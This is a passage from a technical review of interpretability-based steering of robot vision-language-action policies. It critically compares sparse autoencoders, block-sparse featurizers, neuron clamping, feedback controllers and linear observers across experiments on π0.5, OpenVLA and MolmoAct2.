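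Layer 5 may be more fragile because its SAEs have so few live latents. Only about 150 of 1,024 ever fire, and 64 are active at a time, so the average live latent is active more than 40% of the time, compared with about 6% at layer 17. This can't be the full explanation, since layer 0 also has relatively few live latents and removing latents at random did almost no harm there.

Grant and colleagues saw large drops in success after removing single latents from π0.5's action expert, and such drops were also common in GR00T N1.5's action network. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert, though, success fell by 50 points or more in under 10% of cases at almost every layer. Since SmolVLA has a separate action expert, having one is not enough to make a policy depend on single latents.

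Jin and colleagues tested selectivity directly on OpenVLA. For each of 118 events, they removed the latent that scored highest for that event, both in the task containing the event and in another task from the same suite. Success was 64.1% on the tasks containing the event and 63.1% on the others. With 590 rollouts for each figure, the test would probably have detected a real gap of more than about six points. However, both figures are only about 4 points below OpenVLA's normal success rate, so most of these latents had little effect on either task, and the test could hardly have revealed a large difference. It found no sign of selectivity, but a few of the more influential latents could still be selective.

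#### Other directions of the same size

Jin and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently large change to its activations makes the expert fail, even if the direction doesn't come from an SAE. They reduced a selected latent at layer 17 to 60% of its normal value and measured how far this moved the activation at each step. They then moved the activation by the same distance in other directions. This controls for timing as well as size, because both edits are zero when the latent is off.

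Without an edit, π0.5 succeeded in 99% of rollouts. Suppressing the SAE latent lowered this to 77% (95% interval 74% to 80%). Editing a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, lowered it to 79.5% (78.5% to 80%). Changing one raw number in the stream lowered it to 83%, and the best-ranked of 64 random directions lowered it to 89%. The latent had the largest effect, but its interval overlaps with that of the principal component, so an older and simpler method found a direction that reduces success about as much.

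None of these milder edits had a measurable effect on OpenVLA. Success stayed between 70.5% and 73%, compared with 72% without an edit. Removing event-aligned latents completely caused a 19-point drop, but partially suppressing them does not seem to cause a similar one, at least for the latents in this test.

Direction mattered more in a much stronger edit. At OpenVLA's last layer, Jin and colleagues added a latent's decoder direction with a strength of 150, about one and a half times the length of the activation. The policy failed in all 50 rollouts on the Object suite, while it still had a 52% success rate with a random direction of the same length. The random edit made the arm move erratically, whereas the latent's direction drove it far from the task and held it there. So the latent's direction has a specific effect on the arm, but an edit this large outweighs the rest of the activation.

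#### Timing and repeatability

An edit that stays on for a whole rollout may do harm because its effects accumulate and take the robot into situations it never met in training. Jin and colleagues therefore removed latents from layer 17 of the expert for shorter periods on 12 tasks. For each task, they used 15 starting states from which the unedited policy succeeds.

With the selected latent removed throughout the rollout, the robot succeeded 16.7% of the time. Removing it only in the last 30 steps before the expected completion left 71.1% success, compared with 91.7% when a random latent was removed over the same steps. Removing the selected latent only in the last 10 steps left 83.9%. Removing it for 30 steps earlier in the rollout did more harm, leaving 58.3%. But this earlier window was chosen to cover the steps where the latent was most active, so the edit may have done more harm because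 it removed more, not because it came earlier. On two of the 12 tasks, the robot succeeded every time even with the selected latent removed throughout, so a high rank does not guarantee an effect.

The collapse is repeatable. On the Goal suite, Jin and colleagues trained two more SAEs for layer 17 from different random starting points, selected the top three latents from each, and tested them from new starting states. The average drop ranged from 67 to 89 points across the three SAEs. The latents were less consistent. When matched by decoder direction, at most two of the top five in one SAE were also in the top five of another. Researchers can expect to find latents that the expert depends on, but these results don't justify treating any one of them as the policy's own unit for grasping or carrying.

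### Adjusting a movement

If removing a latent stops the robot from working, a smaller edit might change its behaviour and still let it complete tasks. Jin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in the action expert on LIBERO-10. At every layer they tested, task success rose from near zero to normal as $\alpha$ increased, with most of the rise in a narrow range of $\alpha$.

Some of this steepness could come from using success rate as the measure. If an edit gradually shifts the gripper sideways, the success rate will stay high and then drop suddenly when the fingers start to miss the object. A continuous measure, such as how high the robot lifts the object, can show changes that don't appear in the success rate.

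In their main lift experiment, Jin and colleagues amplified two latents separately with $\alpha = 1.5$. The robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher with one and 7.2 cm higher with the other, a visible change in how it did the task, and it still completed the task in every trial. But one of the two latents had been picked at random, so although the experiment shows that amplifying a latent can raise the lift, it gives no reason to think that the ranking finds the right latent.

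Effects were much smaller in a follow-up with different SAEs and latents and 30 new starting states for each task. The table shows results for a latent from layer 5 of the expert on the task "put the bowl on the stove".

| Scale $\alpha$ | Change in maximum lift | 95% interval | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | −14.5 to −13.7 | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | −0.9 to 0.0 | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (no edit) | 0 | – | 30 of 30 |
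| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 0.4 to 1.5 | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 0.1 to 1.1 | 30 of 30 |

Halving the latent has little effect on the lift, but removing it prevents the lift. Removal reduced the lift by 14 cm, so the normal lift must be at least that high, and the largest gain is about 7% or less. Doubling the latent gave no more lift than multiplying it by 1.5.

This time, the lift was 2.2 cm higher with the selected latent than with a random one, both at $\alpha = 1.5$. Amplifying the random latent must therefore have lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm, whereas in the main experiment a random latent had raised it by at least 6 cm. Random latents can evidently raise or lower the lift, so comparing the selected latent with only one of them is weak evidence of whether it is special. On a second task, lifting a carton of milk, amplifying the selected latent raised the lift compared with no edit, but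 no more than amplifying a random latent did.

Jin and colleagues also tried steering a real robot, using one arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed research robot on wheels. They fine-tuned π0.5 to approach a red or yellow pile of chips as instructed, and swapped the piles' positions between trials so that the policy could not succeed by repeating one movement. They then suppressed latents in the action expert by varying amounts and measured how far the end-effector stayed from the named pile.

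At layer 17, stronger suppression left the arm farther from the correct pile. The results at the two earlier layers were noisier. This confirms that editing latents can affect a physical robot, but the effect is closer to breaking the behaviour than to steering it. The distance to the red chips grows if the arm goes to the yellow ones, and also if it stops early or wanders off. Jin and colleagues used only mild suppression on the hardware because strong edits in simulation could make the arm swing widely, which would endanger the robot and anyone near it. As the transition from normal behaviour to collapse is so steep, a slightly excessive edit could have the same result. (On the same robot, they also tried a method that edits neurons without an SAE, with weak and variable results.)

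### Producing a movement

Jin and colleagues tested whether amplifying a latent could produce a lift. They gave π0.5 an instruction that did not involve handling objects and amplified the latent from the bowl-and-stove experiment. The unedited policy ignored the instruction and put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. With the latent amplified, the bowl rose 4.1 cm less on average than without an edit (95% interval 1.1 to 7.1 cm less). It rose 0.6 cm more than with ten random latents amplified in the same way, a difference well within the noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that they cannot claim to have induced the movement.

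The scaling rule may be part of the cause, since it can't activate a latent that is at zero, and the relevant latents may be at zero when the policy isn't about to lift anything. Setting the value directly avoids this problem.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results on OpenVLA with such an edit. They trained SAEs on layer 20 and named latents by an automatic rule. For example, they called a latent "move up" if the policy's next action was upwards at least 90% of the time when the latent fired. They then clamped the latent at 1.5 times its highest value in the training data throughout rollouts of a task they had not used to train the SAE or choose the names. The table shows how often the policy commanded the arm to move in the named direction for six of the 14 combinations of suite and direction.

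| Suite and direction | No edit | Named latent | Other latents | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, −x | 8% | 99% | 3% | 7% |
| Object, up | 14% | 100% | 13% | 11% |
| Goal, +y | 0% | 97% | 8% | 1% |
| Goal, turn | 14% | 92% | 14% | 18% |
| Spatial, down | 34% | 68% | 33% | 40% |
| Object, down | 35% | 54% | 20% | 31% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, clamping one latent raised the share from at most 25% to at least 92%. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from where it was without the edit, though no distance was measured for the turn. Controls of the same strength barely changed the arm's direction, so general damage can't explain the result. Each suite contributed only six to eight starting states, but the differences are too large and consistent for that to matter much.

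The clamp does produce a behaviour, though a very simple one. "Up" and "left" are components of the action that OpenVLA outputs, so a programmer could set them directly, just as they could set the gripper command. Ahmed and colleagues use the clamp only to check that the policy acts through the latents they have named. Moving steadily in one direction is also much simpler than lifting a bowl, which requires the right movements in the right order.

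On π0.5, the same approach moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. In the action expert, clamping a latent named for movement along +x reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, while clamping random latents raised it to 48%. Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to the gradient of the action, which gives the direction the activation must move in to increase the action. All nine named latents they tested pointed slightly against the gradient, as did directions they had trained with labels to predict the same actions. The latents that pointed along the gradient mostly had the opposite label and predicted the action poorly. Clamping one of these raised the share of +x steps from 36% to 100%, but task success fell from 100% to zero.

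Flow matching offers a possible explanation. At each small step, the action expert receives a mixture $x_\tau$ of noise $\epsilon$ and the action $a$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. It has to output the shift that leads from one to the other:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a, \qquad a-\epsilon = \frac{a-x_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For a given target action, the required shift gets smaller as $x_\tau$ gets larger. Near the end of the process, $x_\tau$ is almost the finished action, so a latent that tracks the input will predict the action very well. But if an edit makes the input seem to contain more +x than it does, the expert will compensate by moving the result towards −x. Ahmed and colleagues find that much of the expert's activity at the last step copies the action it is producing. If this explanation is right, latents that predict the action at the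 first step, when the input is still pure noise, should push the arm in the direction they are named for. On a real robot arm, however, they found no latent at that step that predicted the action well enough to be named.

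## Redirecting the robot to a different object

By overwriting one of the policy's outputs, a programmer could produce the single-axis movements that Ahmed and colleagues did, but could not set which object the robot chooses. Anyone watching can also tell whether the robot has fetched the banana when the instruction names the apple. Object choice is therefore the clearest discrete behaviour that researchers have steered in a robot policy so far.

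*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) compares SAEs with block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), in which each feature is a small subspace rather than a single direction. In closed-loop trials, SAE edits usually sent the robot to the object that the instruction did not name, and BSF edits did so every time.

### Why one direction may be too few

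The case for BSFs starts from the objection that an SAE latent has only one direction, so turning it up gives more of the same thing. But a gripper's position has three coordinates, and the camera's viewpoint and the gap between the gripper's fingers also vary continuously. An SAE can still reconstruct activations that carry such a variable by using a different latent for each small range of values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found that days of the week, colours and temperatures form smooth curved shapes in a language model's activations, and that SAEs break these shapes into fragments, often with several redundant latents covering the same stretch.

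*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* illustrates the problem with a helix, a one-dimensional curve that needs three dimensions. Suppose a policy stores some quantity as a position on a helix of radius 1 that rises by 1 with every turn. The curve starts at $(1, 0, 0)$, and a quarter turn later it is at $(0, 1, 0.25)$. An SAE might have one latent for the arc around each of these points. If a researcher turns up the quarter-turn latent while the other is still on, the result is $(1, 1, 0.25)$. This point is 1.41 from the axis, so it is off the helix and represents no value of the quantity. To land on the curve, the researcher also has to turn off the first latent, which requires knowing that the two belong together. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is so often ineffective or brittle.

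A BSF learns such groups during training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced the method for image models. It divides the code into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each and reconstructs the activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is the row of $b$ numbers in block $g$, and $D_g$ is a matrix whose $b$ rows are directions in the stream. The encoder is

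$$z = \Pi_k(xW + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$ and sets the others to zero. A block is therefore on or off as a whole, but when it is on, its numbers can take any values. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block gives the variety, such as which point on the helix.

With $b = 1$, each block has one number and one direction, and the sum becomes $\sum_g z_g d_g$, the SAE's formula without its constant offset. Keeping the longest blocks then means keeping the largest absolute values, which gives a TopK SAE whose latents can also be negative. The SAEs in the robot study are of this kind and were trained on the same data with the same procedure as the BSFs. With $b = 3$, a single block can hold the whole helix, and the quarter turn changes that block's code from $(1,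 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 0.25)$.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The block that best matched a shape explained 93% to 97% of the variance in that shape's contribution, depending on the type of BSF, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This test favours BSFs because the data have exactly the structure BSFs assume. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with 128 shapes and got 77% for BSFs and 36% for single SAE latents. Grouping the latents after training raised the SAE's figure to as much as 65%. They also found that BSFs split some shapes between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as shapes, and that in real image models most features were spread over several blocks.

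So a BSF reduces the splitting but doesn't remove it. In the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun note that a VLA's activations follow a trajectory over time and suggest that such models will need their own variant of the BSF.

Blocks in robot policies group related things. One block in MolmoAct2 varies with how far the gripper is open, and two SAE latents split the same activity, one for each side of the gripper. A block in π0.5 responds to containers in both the camera images and the instruction, and different words for containers occupy different parts of the block. The steering experiments use three-dimensional blocks, which may be too small for some features. When blocks had room for 16 dimensions, MolmoAct2's features effectively used about 5.3 on average.

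### Three places to change the target

The steering experiments use MolmoAct2, a policy from the Allen Institute for AI. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backbone and an action expert with 36 layers each. Each layer of the expert reads the keys and values of the backbone layer at the same depth. The expert uses flow matching, as π0.5's does, so its movements vary a little with the starting noise.

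The researchers trained their featurizers on about 52 million activations from 45,344 DROID episodes. They kept every image, text and state token separate, whereas Swann and colleagues mostly averaged them. For each activation, the BSF uses about 21 blocks of three numbers and the SAE uses about 63 latents, so both have the same number of active values.

In the open-loop test, two objects lie at opposite ends of a table, such as a banana on the left and an apple on the right, and the instruction names one of them ("pick up the banana"). The objects are far enough apart that the first action chunk shows which one the arm is heading for, so the researchers did not have to run the whole task. They tested 13 pairs of objects in two mirrored layouts, naming each object in turn, for a total of 52 comparisons.

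They redirected the arm in three ways. The semantic edit changes what the robot looks for. It acts on the token for the noun after layer 3, counting from 0, and swaps the contribution of a selected set $S$ of features for the one they make under the other instruction:

$$x' = x + \sum_{g \in S} \big(z_g^{\text{other}} - z_g\big) D_g$$

This edit is residual-preserving, and it requires no choice of steering strength because the other instruction determines its size. It comes late enough that the first four layers of the action expert still read keys and values computed from the original noun.

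The visual edit changes where the objects appear to be. It acts after layer 7 on 63 image tokens, a fixed nine-by-seven window of patches covering the part of the table where the objects can lie. It sets the selected features at each patch to their values at the same patch in the mirrored scene. This requires activations from an image in which the objects have already swapped places.

The geometric edit changes the arm's target position. It adds one fixed vector after layer 23 at the action-readout token, where the backbone represents that position.

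### Activation patching as a yardstick

A weak effect could mean that the features are poor or that no edit at that site would do much. Activation patching helps distinguish these explanations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. For the semantic site, the researchers ran the policy with "pick up the apple", saved the full activation at the noun and inserted it into the run with "pick up the banana". Patching at each of the three sites sent the arm towards the other object. Because patching uses no featurizer, it shows how much an edit at a site can do when nothing is lost in reconstruction.

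The researchers then compared where the predicted action chunk ends with and without each intervention. If patching moves this endpoint by $\Delta x_{\text{patch}}$ and the feature edit moves it by $\Delta x_{\text{steer}}$, both averaged over six draws of noise, the recovery is

$$R = 100\,\frac{\langle \Delta x_{\text{steer}},\, \Delta x_{\text{patch}}\rangle}{\lVert \Delta x_{\text{patch}} \rVert^2}$$

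Suppose patching moves the endpoint 20 cm to the right. An edit that moves it 16 cm to the right has a recovery of 80%, even if the edit also moves the endpoint 10 cm upwards, because the formula counts only movement in the direction of the patching effect. A high recovery therefore shows that the arm sets off towards the right side of the table, but not that it will reach the object.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. The robot study avoids one common problem because its replacement activations come from ordinary scenes and instructions rather than artificially corrupted ones. But recovery is its only measure of how well the open-loop edits work, while the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability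 Auditable* (2026) includes repeating such tests with alternative metrics.

### Fewer features, but not fewer numbers

An automated search chose the features. It ranked them by how much their activity differed between the original and redirected conditions, then added them to a set until the edit recovered at least 75% of the patching effect. It then removed features one at a time as long as recovery stayed above 75%. The researchers froze the set and tested it with new noise on inputs the search had not used.

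These held-out inputs differ between the edits. For the semantic edit, the two objects swap places, so a set of latents that only encoded "go left" would fail. For the visual edit, the instruction names the other object. The geometric edit has the hardest test, on a pair of objects not used in the search.

The table gives averages over the 52 comparisons. The fourth column is the number of values an edit changes at each token, which is three times the number of BSF blocks.

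| Edit | Featurizer | Features | Values | Held-out recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | BSF | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| Semantic | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Visual | BSF | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| Visual | SAE | 36.25 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Geometric | BSF | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
| Geometric | SAE | 1.00 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

The SAE is clearly better at the visual edit. The BSF is slightly ahead at the other two, but the gaps are under two points and have no error bars. A BSF with Fisher-weighted training reached 88.3% on the visual edit and did worse than the ordinary BSF on the other two. Since the search stops as soon as a set passes 75%, the exact recovery also depends on how far past 75% the last feature pushed it.

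*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* emphasises that BSF edits are more compact. They do involve fewer features for a person to inspect, but each BSF feature has three numbers and each SAE latent has one, and in all three edits the BSF changed more values than the SAE. This difference in size also affects two other results in the paper. Removing one BSF block displaced the predicted gripper position more than removing one latent, and a linear probe could read variables such as gripper state and task progress more accurately from one block than from one latent. Having three numbers gives a block an advantage on both measures, whether or not the numbers belong together.

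The geometric result also counts against the original objection to SAEs. Target position is a good example of a variable that shouldn't fit on one direction, yet a single latent redirected the arm almost as well as patching did. This probably worked because the two objects are always at opposite ends of the table, so the edit only has to shift the target from one end to the other, which one direction can do. Sending the arm to any chosen point on the table would be a much better test of whether blocks help.

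### The closed-loop test

The researchers tested only the semantic edit in closed-loop rollouts. They instructed the robot to pick up one object and put it in the basket, while the edit replaced the noun's features with those of a different object at every step. They steered three pairs of objects in both directions, with ten trials per direction, for a total of 60 trials per method. They placed the objects and the basket at random in every trial. The researchers do not report whether the arm was real or simulated.

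SAE edits made the robot go for the intended object in 88.3% of trials, grasp it in 83.3% and put it in the basket in 75.0%. The figures for BSF edits were 100%, 96.7% and 93.3%. The appendix gives the counts for each direction, out of ten:

| Named object → intended object | SAE latents | SAE: went for it | SAE: completed | BSF blocks | BSF: went for it | BSF: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
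| Apple → banana | 2 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Banana → apple | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Cable → bowl | 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Bowl → cable | 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Towel → mouse | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Mouse → towel | 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The SAE edits completed 75% of trials with the apple and banana, 85% with the bowl and cable, and 65% with the mouse and towel. The BSF edits completed 90%, 100% and 90% on the same pairs. A single edit, towel to mouse, accounts for four of the SAE's seven failures to go for the intended object and six of its 15 failures to complete the task.

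Treating every trial as independent gives 95% intervals for task completion of about 63% to 84% for the SAE and 84% to 97% for the BSF. But the ten trials in each direction use the same set of features, so the comparison is effectively between six edits per method. The robot completed more trials with the BSF edit in all six directions. If the methods were equally good, one of them would do better in all six only about 3% of the time, so the BSF's advantage is probably real for these objects.

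The BSF's advantage may not come from the geometry of its blocks. On average, the BSF edits changed 2.3 blocks, or seven values, while the SAE edits changed 2.5 latents. The search kept each set close to the smallest that recovered 75% of the patching effect on the first action chunk. Perhaps a set that small is not quite enough to keep the robot redirected for a whole rollout, and the BSF did better because it replaced more of the noun's representation. Editing seven SAE latents would test this. The block geometry also does not obviously help with related objects, since the edits between apple and banana needed two or three blocks, while changing a mouse into a towel needed only one.

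### How reliable the redirection is

These are the best results so far for editing a robot policy's latents, judged by the requirements for reliable control. The hit rate is high, and the completed tasks are good evidence that the edit mostly preserves the robot's competence, because the robot still has to grasp the object and find the basket.

The study reports neither an unsteered baseline nor a random-feature control for the closed-loop test. Steering each pair in both directions partly makes up for this. A robot that preferred apples would do well in only one direction, and one that ignored the instruction and chose at random would go for the intended object about half the time, so neither would produce 60 out of 60. A random edit is also unlikely to send the robot to one particular object and leave it able to finish the task.

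The lack of a baseline from the unedited policy matters more for the failures. Seven of the SAE's 15 incomplete trials failed at the choice of object and eight failed later, as did all four of the BSF's. MolmoAct2 may drop objects or miss the basket about as often without steering, in which case the edits did no harm at that stage. Running the unedited policy on the same six instructions would settle this.

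The transfer test was fairly demanding in some respects, because the search used the shorter instruction "pick up the banana" in two mirrored layouts, while the trials used new scenes, random positions and a longer task. However, each edit was specific to one pair of objects and one direction. Nobody tested whether the features that redirect the robot from an apple to a banana would also redirect it from a towel to a banana, so an operator would have to repeat the search for every new pair. Six edits are also a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected from all possible edits and all six worked, up to about 39% of the others could fail. All the results come from one policy and one form of instruction.

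The researchers explain that closed-loop visual and geometric edits would have to track moving parts of the image and adapt to the robot's state. An edit to the noun can stay fixed throughout the rollout because the noun is the same at every step. But a fixed window of image patches soon includes the arm, and it no longer contains the object once the robot lifts it. A vector that shifts the target to the other end of the table makes sense at the start of a reach but not when the gripper is already there. The continuous variables that motivated BSFs therefore haven't been tested in closed loop, and the success so far is with object identity, which is closer to a discrete variable.

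The semantic edit is also a complicated way to do something simple. Early in the network, it replaces part of one word's representation with part of another's. An operator who wants the banana could change the word in the instruction. Someone who can edit activations but not the instruction could insert the full activation for "banana" at the same token, without any SAE or BSF. The researchers compared their open-loop edits against this patch but did not report running it in closed loop, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing a few features works any better than replacing the whole activation.

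## Steering without a sparse autoencoder

Finding a steering direction with an SAE takes a lot of data and work. Training the SAEs and BSFs for MolmoAct2 took about 52 million recorded activations, and the researchers then had to search for which features to edit. When the edit is a fixed addition, the result is a single vector added to the residual stream. Other researchers have found such vectors with much less data, or have steered robots in other ways without changing the policy's weights. An SAE is therefore worth training only if it works better than these methods or does something they can't.

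### Clamping neurons

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues edited the policy's own neurons, partly because open robot datasets are small for training SAEs. The feed-forward part of each transformer layer computes an activation $f_i(x)$ for every neuron $i$. It then sums the neurons' fixed vectors $w_i$, each weighted by its activation:

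$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but the policy learned the vectors itself and nothing forces most of the activations to zero.

To name a neuron, Häon and colleagues treat $w_i$ as if it were the model's final output and look at which tokens it makes most likely. One neuron in PaliGemma, for example, favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They pick a set $S$ of neurons whose top tokens fit a word such as "slow" and clamp them all at a fixed value $\alpha$, which changes the stream by

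$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

Finding the neurons requires only the model's weights, with no recordings or rollouts.

One test of the method used OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, with sets of 10 or 20 neurons clamped at several strengths and ten rollouts per task. The end-effector moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. Because this compares two edits with each other, it doesn't show whether the "fast" edit speeds the arm up or the "slow" edit slows it down.

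A test on a real UR5 arm suggests the latter. The policy was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. It could not do the tasks on this arm without further training, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of a toy penguin carried at different heights and 120 of a toy seal moved at different speeds. Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" edit gave the lowest paths and the "slow" edit gave the slowest commands, but the "high" and "fast" edits gave results much like those with no edit. Random vectors had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than the edit. The speed test was not closed-loop, because the robot always carried out the unedited command and the researchers only computed what the edited policy would have done.

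Jin and colleagues later tried the method with π0.5 on their Mobile ALOHA robot. They told it to "approach the chips" without naming a colour, and steered it with either six neuron vectors whose top tokens related to red or six whose top tokens related to yellow. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. They tested colour rather than speed or height, and used a different model and robot, so this is not quite a failed replication. It suggests, though, that a neuron whose top tokens have a clear meaning may have no useful effect on the arm.

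*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* gives another, more general reason to distrust the names. Tools for language models rely on things that VLAs often lack, such as a single matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Without them, the tools still give plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. In π0.5, for example, the movement comes from an action expert that outputs no tokens.

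### Setting the strength by feedback

A fixed clamp pushes just as hard when the arm is reaching as when it is putting a mug in a microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, vary the strength during the rollout instead. They choose ten neurons in OpenVLA related to words for motion, measure the height or speed $c_t$ of the end-effector at each step, and compare it with a target $c^*$. The error is $e_t = c^* - c_t$, and their simpler controller sets the strength to

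$$\alpha_t = p\,e_t + q\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_t) + r\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. Its three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in error, and the constants $p$, $q$ and $r$ weight them. Babu and colleagues limit $\alpha_t$ to between 0 and 20. The target height is twice the starting height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s.

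Their other controller is a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. They train one for each task by reinforcement learning, with one reward for height or speed and another for completing the task.

With the learned controller, OpenVLA completed 73.88% of rollouts when steered for height and 76.12% when steered for speed, compared with 71.37% without steering. These success rates don't show whether the arm moved higher or faster, so the table also gives the measured height and speed. All figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

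| Strength | Success, height steering | Change in mean height | Success, speed steering | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | – | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | −0.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | −0.3 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | −3.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | −0.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | −0.5 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

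The controllers kept the success rate up, but the arm moved no higher and no faster than without an edit. Even a fixed strength of 20 lowered and slowed the arm on average, while ruining the policy. Babu and colleagues argue that mean height is a poor measure because the hand has to go down to grasp things. They prefer the area above a threshold, which adds up how far and for how long the hand is above a set height. By that measure, the learned controller raised the hand slightly on three suites and lowered it on one, but the differences were far smaller than the spread between rollouts. The measure also grows with the length of a rollout, so a robot that fails and keeps moving its arm can score well.

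The evidence is better on SimplerEnv, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed steering strength of 20 gave 25.2 cm/s but only 14.9% success. So feedback can sometimes change speed moderately without the usual drop in success. The higher success rate is less surprising given that training rewarded the controller for completing the task.

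### The smallest edit that changes a reading

If a researcher can label the behaviour they want, they can look for its direction directly. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a linear observer, which estimates a quantity such as the height of the hand from the activation $x$:

$$\hat\xi = w^\top x + b$$

The observer's parameters, $w$ and $b$, are fit to recorded rollouts. In four VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5, such observers explained 81% to 100% of the variance in hand position, but they were much less accurate at predicting the next movement.

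To steer, they ask for the smallest edit $u$ that brings the reading into a chosen range. Suppose the reading is too low and has to rise to $t$, the bottom of the range. The edit must satisfy $w^\top(x+u) + b = t$, which means $w^\top u = t - \hat\xi$. Any edit can be split into a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$u = c\,w + v, \qquad w^\top v = 0$$

Then $w^\top u = c\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the requirement fixes $c$ and says nothing about $v$. The squared length of the edit is $c^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$, which is smallest when $v = 0$. The answer is therefore

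$$u = \frac{t - \hat\xi}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

When the reading is above the range, $t$ is the top of the range, and when the reading is already in the range, the edit is zero.

For example, take $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, 0.5)$, which gives a reading of 5. If the range is 10 to 15, the reading has to rise by 5. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 25$, the edit is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Changing only the first number in $x$ would require a shift of 1.67 to reach the same reading.

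The observer takes as input the average over all token positions in the backbone. The edit adds the same $u$ at every position, which is the smallest change that shifts the average by $u$. Unlike a fixed vector, the edit is zero when the policy is already doing what the researcher wants. It adds about 1% to the computing time.

The formula guarantees the observer's reading but not the robot's behaviour. *ObserverBench* (2026) points out that an observer can correctly measure how far a model is from a target and still supply an unhelpful direction for reaching it. Ahmed and colleagues found this problem in π0.5's action expert, where directions trained with labels moved the arm the wrong way. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead edited the backbone of π0 and π0-FAST, and found that larger shifts along $w$ generally produced larger movements in the intended direction.

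The researchers ran closed-loop tests on π0.5, with 100 rollouts per method in simulation and 50 on a real DROID robot. The table shows how often the robot did what they preferred.

| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Changed prompt | Clamped neurons | Linear observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
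| Take a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

This simple method worked well. The robot chose the preferred object in all 50 rollouts of both object tasks, so the true rate is probably at least 93%. The grasp results may be even better evidence of control, because the edit reversed the policy's strong bias toward the wrong grasp. With every method, the robot could still pick up the mug.

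The object tests were easier than the MolmoAct2 redirection tests, where SAE edits overrode the named object 88% of the time. The unedited robot took each object about half the time, so the edit only had to determine which one it took. The researchers didn't test whether the robot could finish the blender or oven task afterwards. They fitted each observer to 50 rollouts of the unedited policy on the same task, so it is unknown whether an observer for the banana would work in a different scene.

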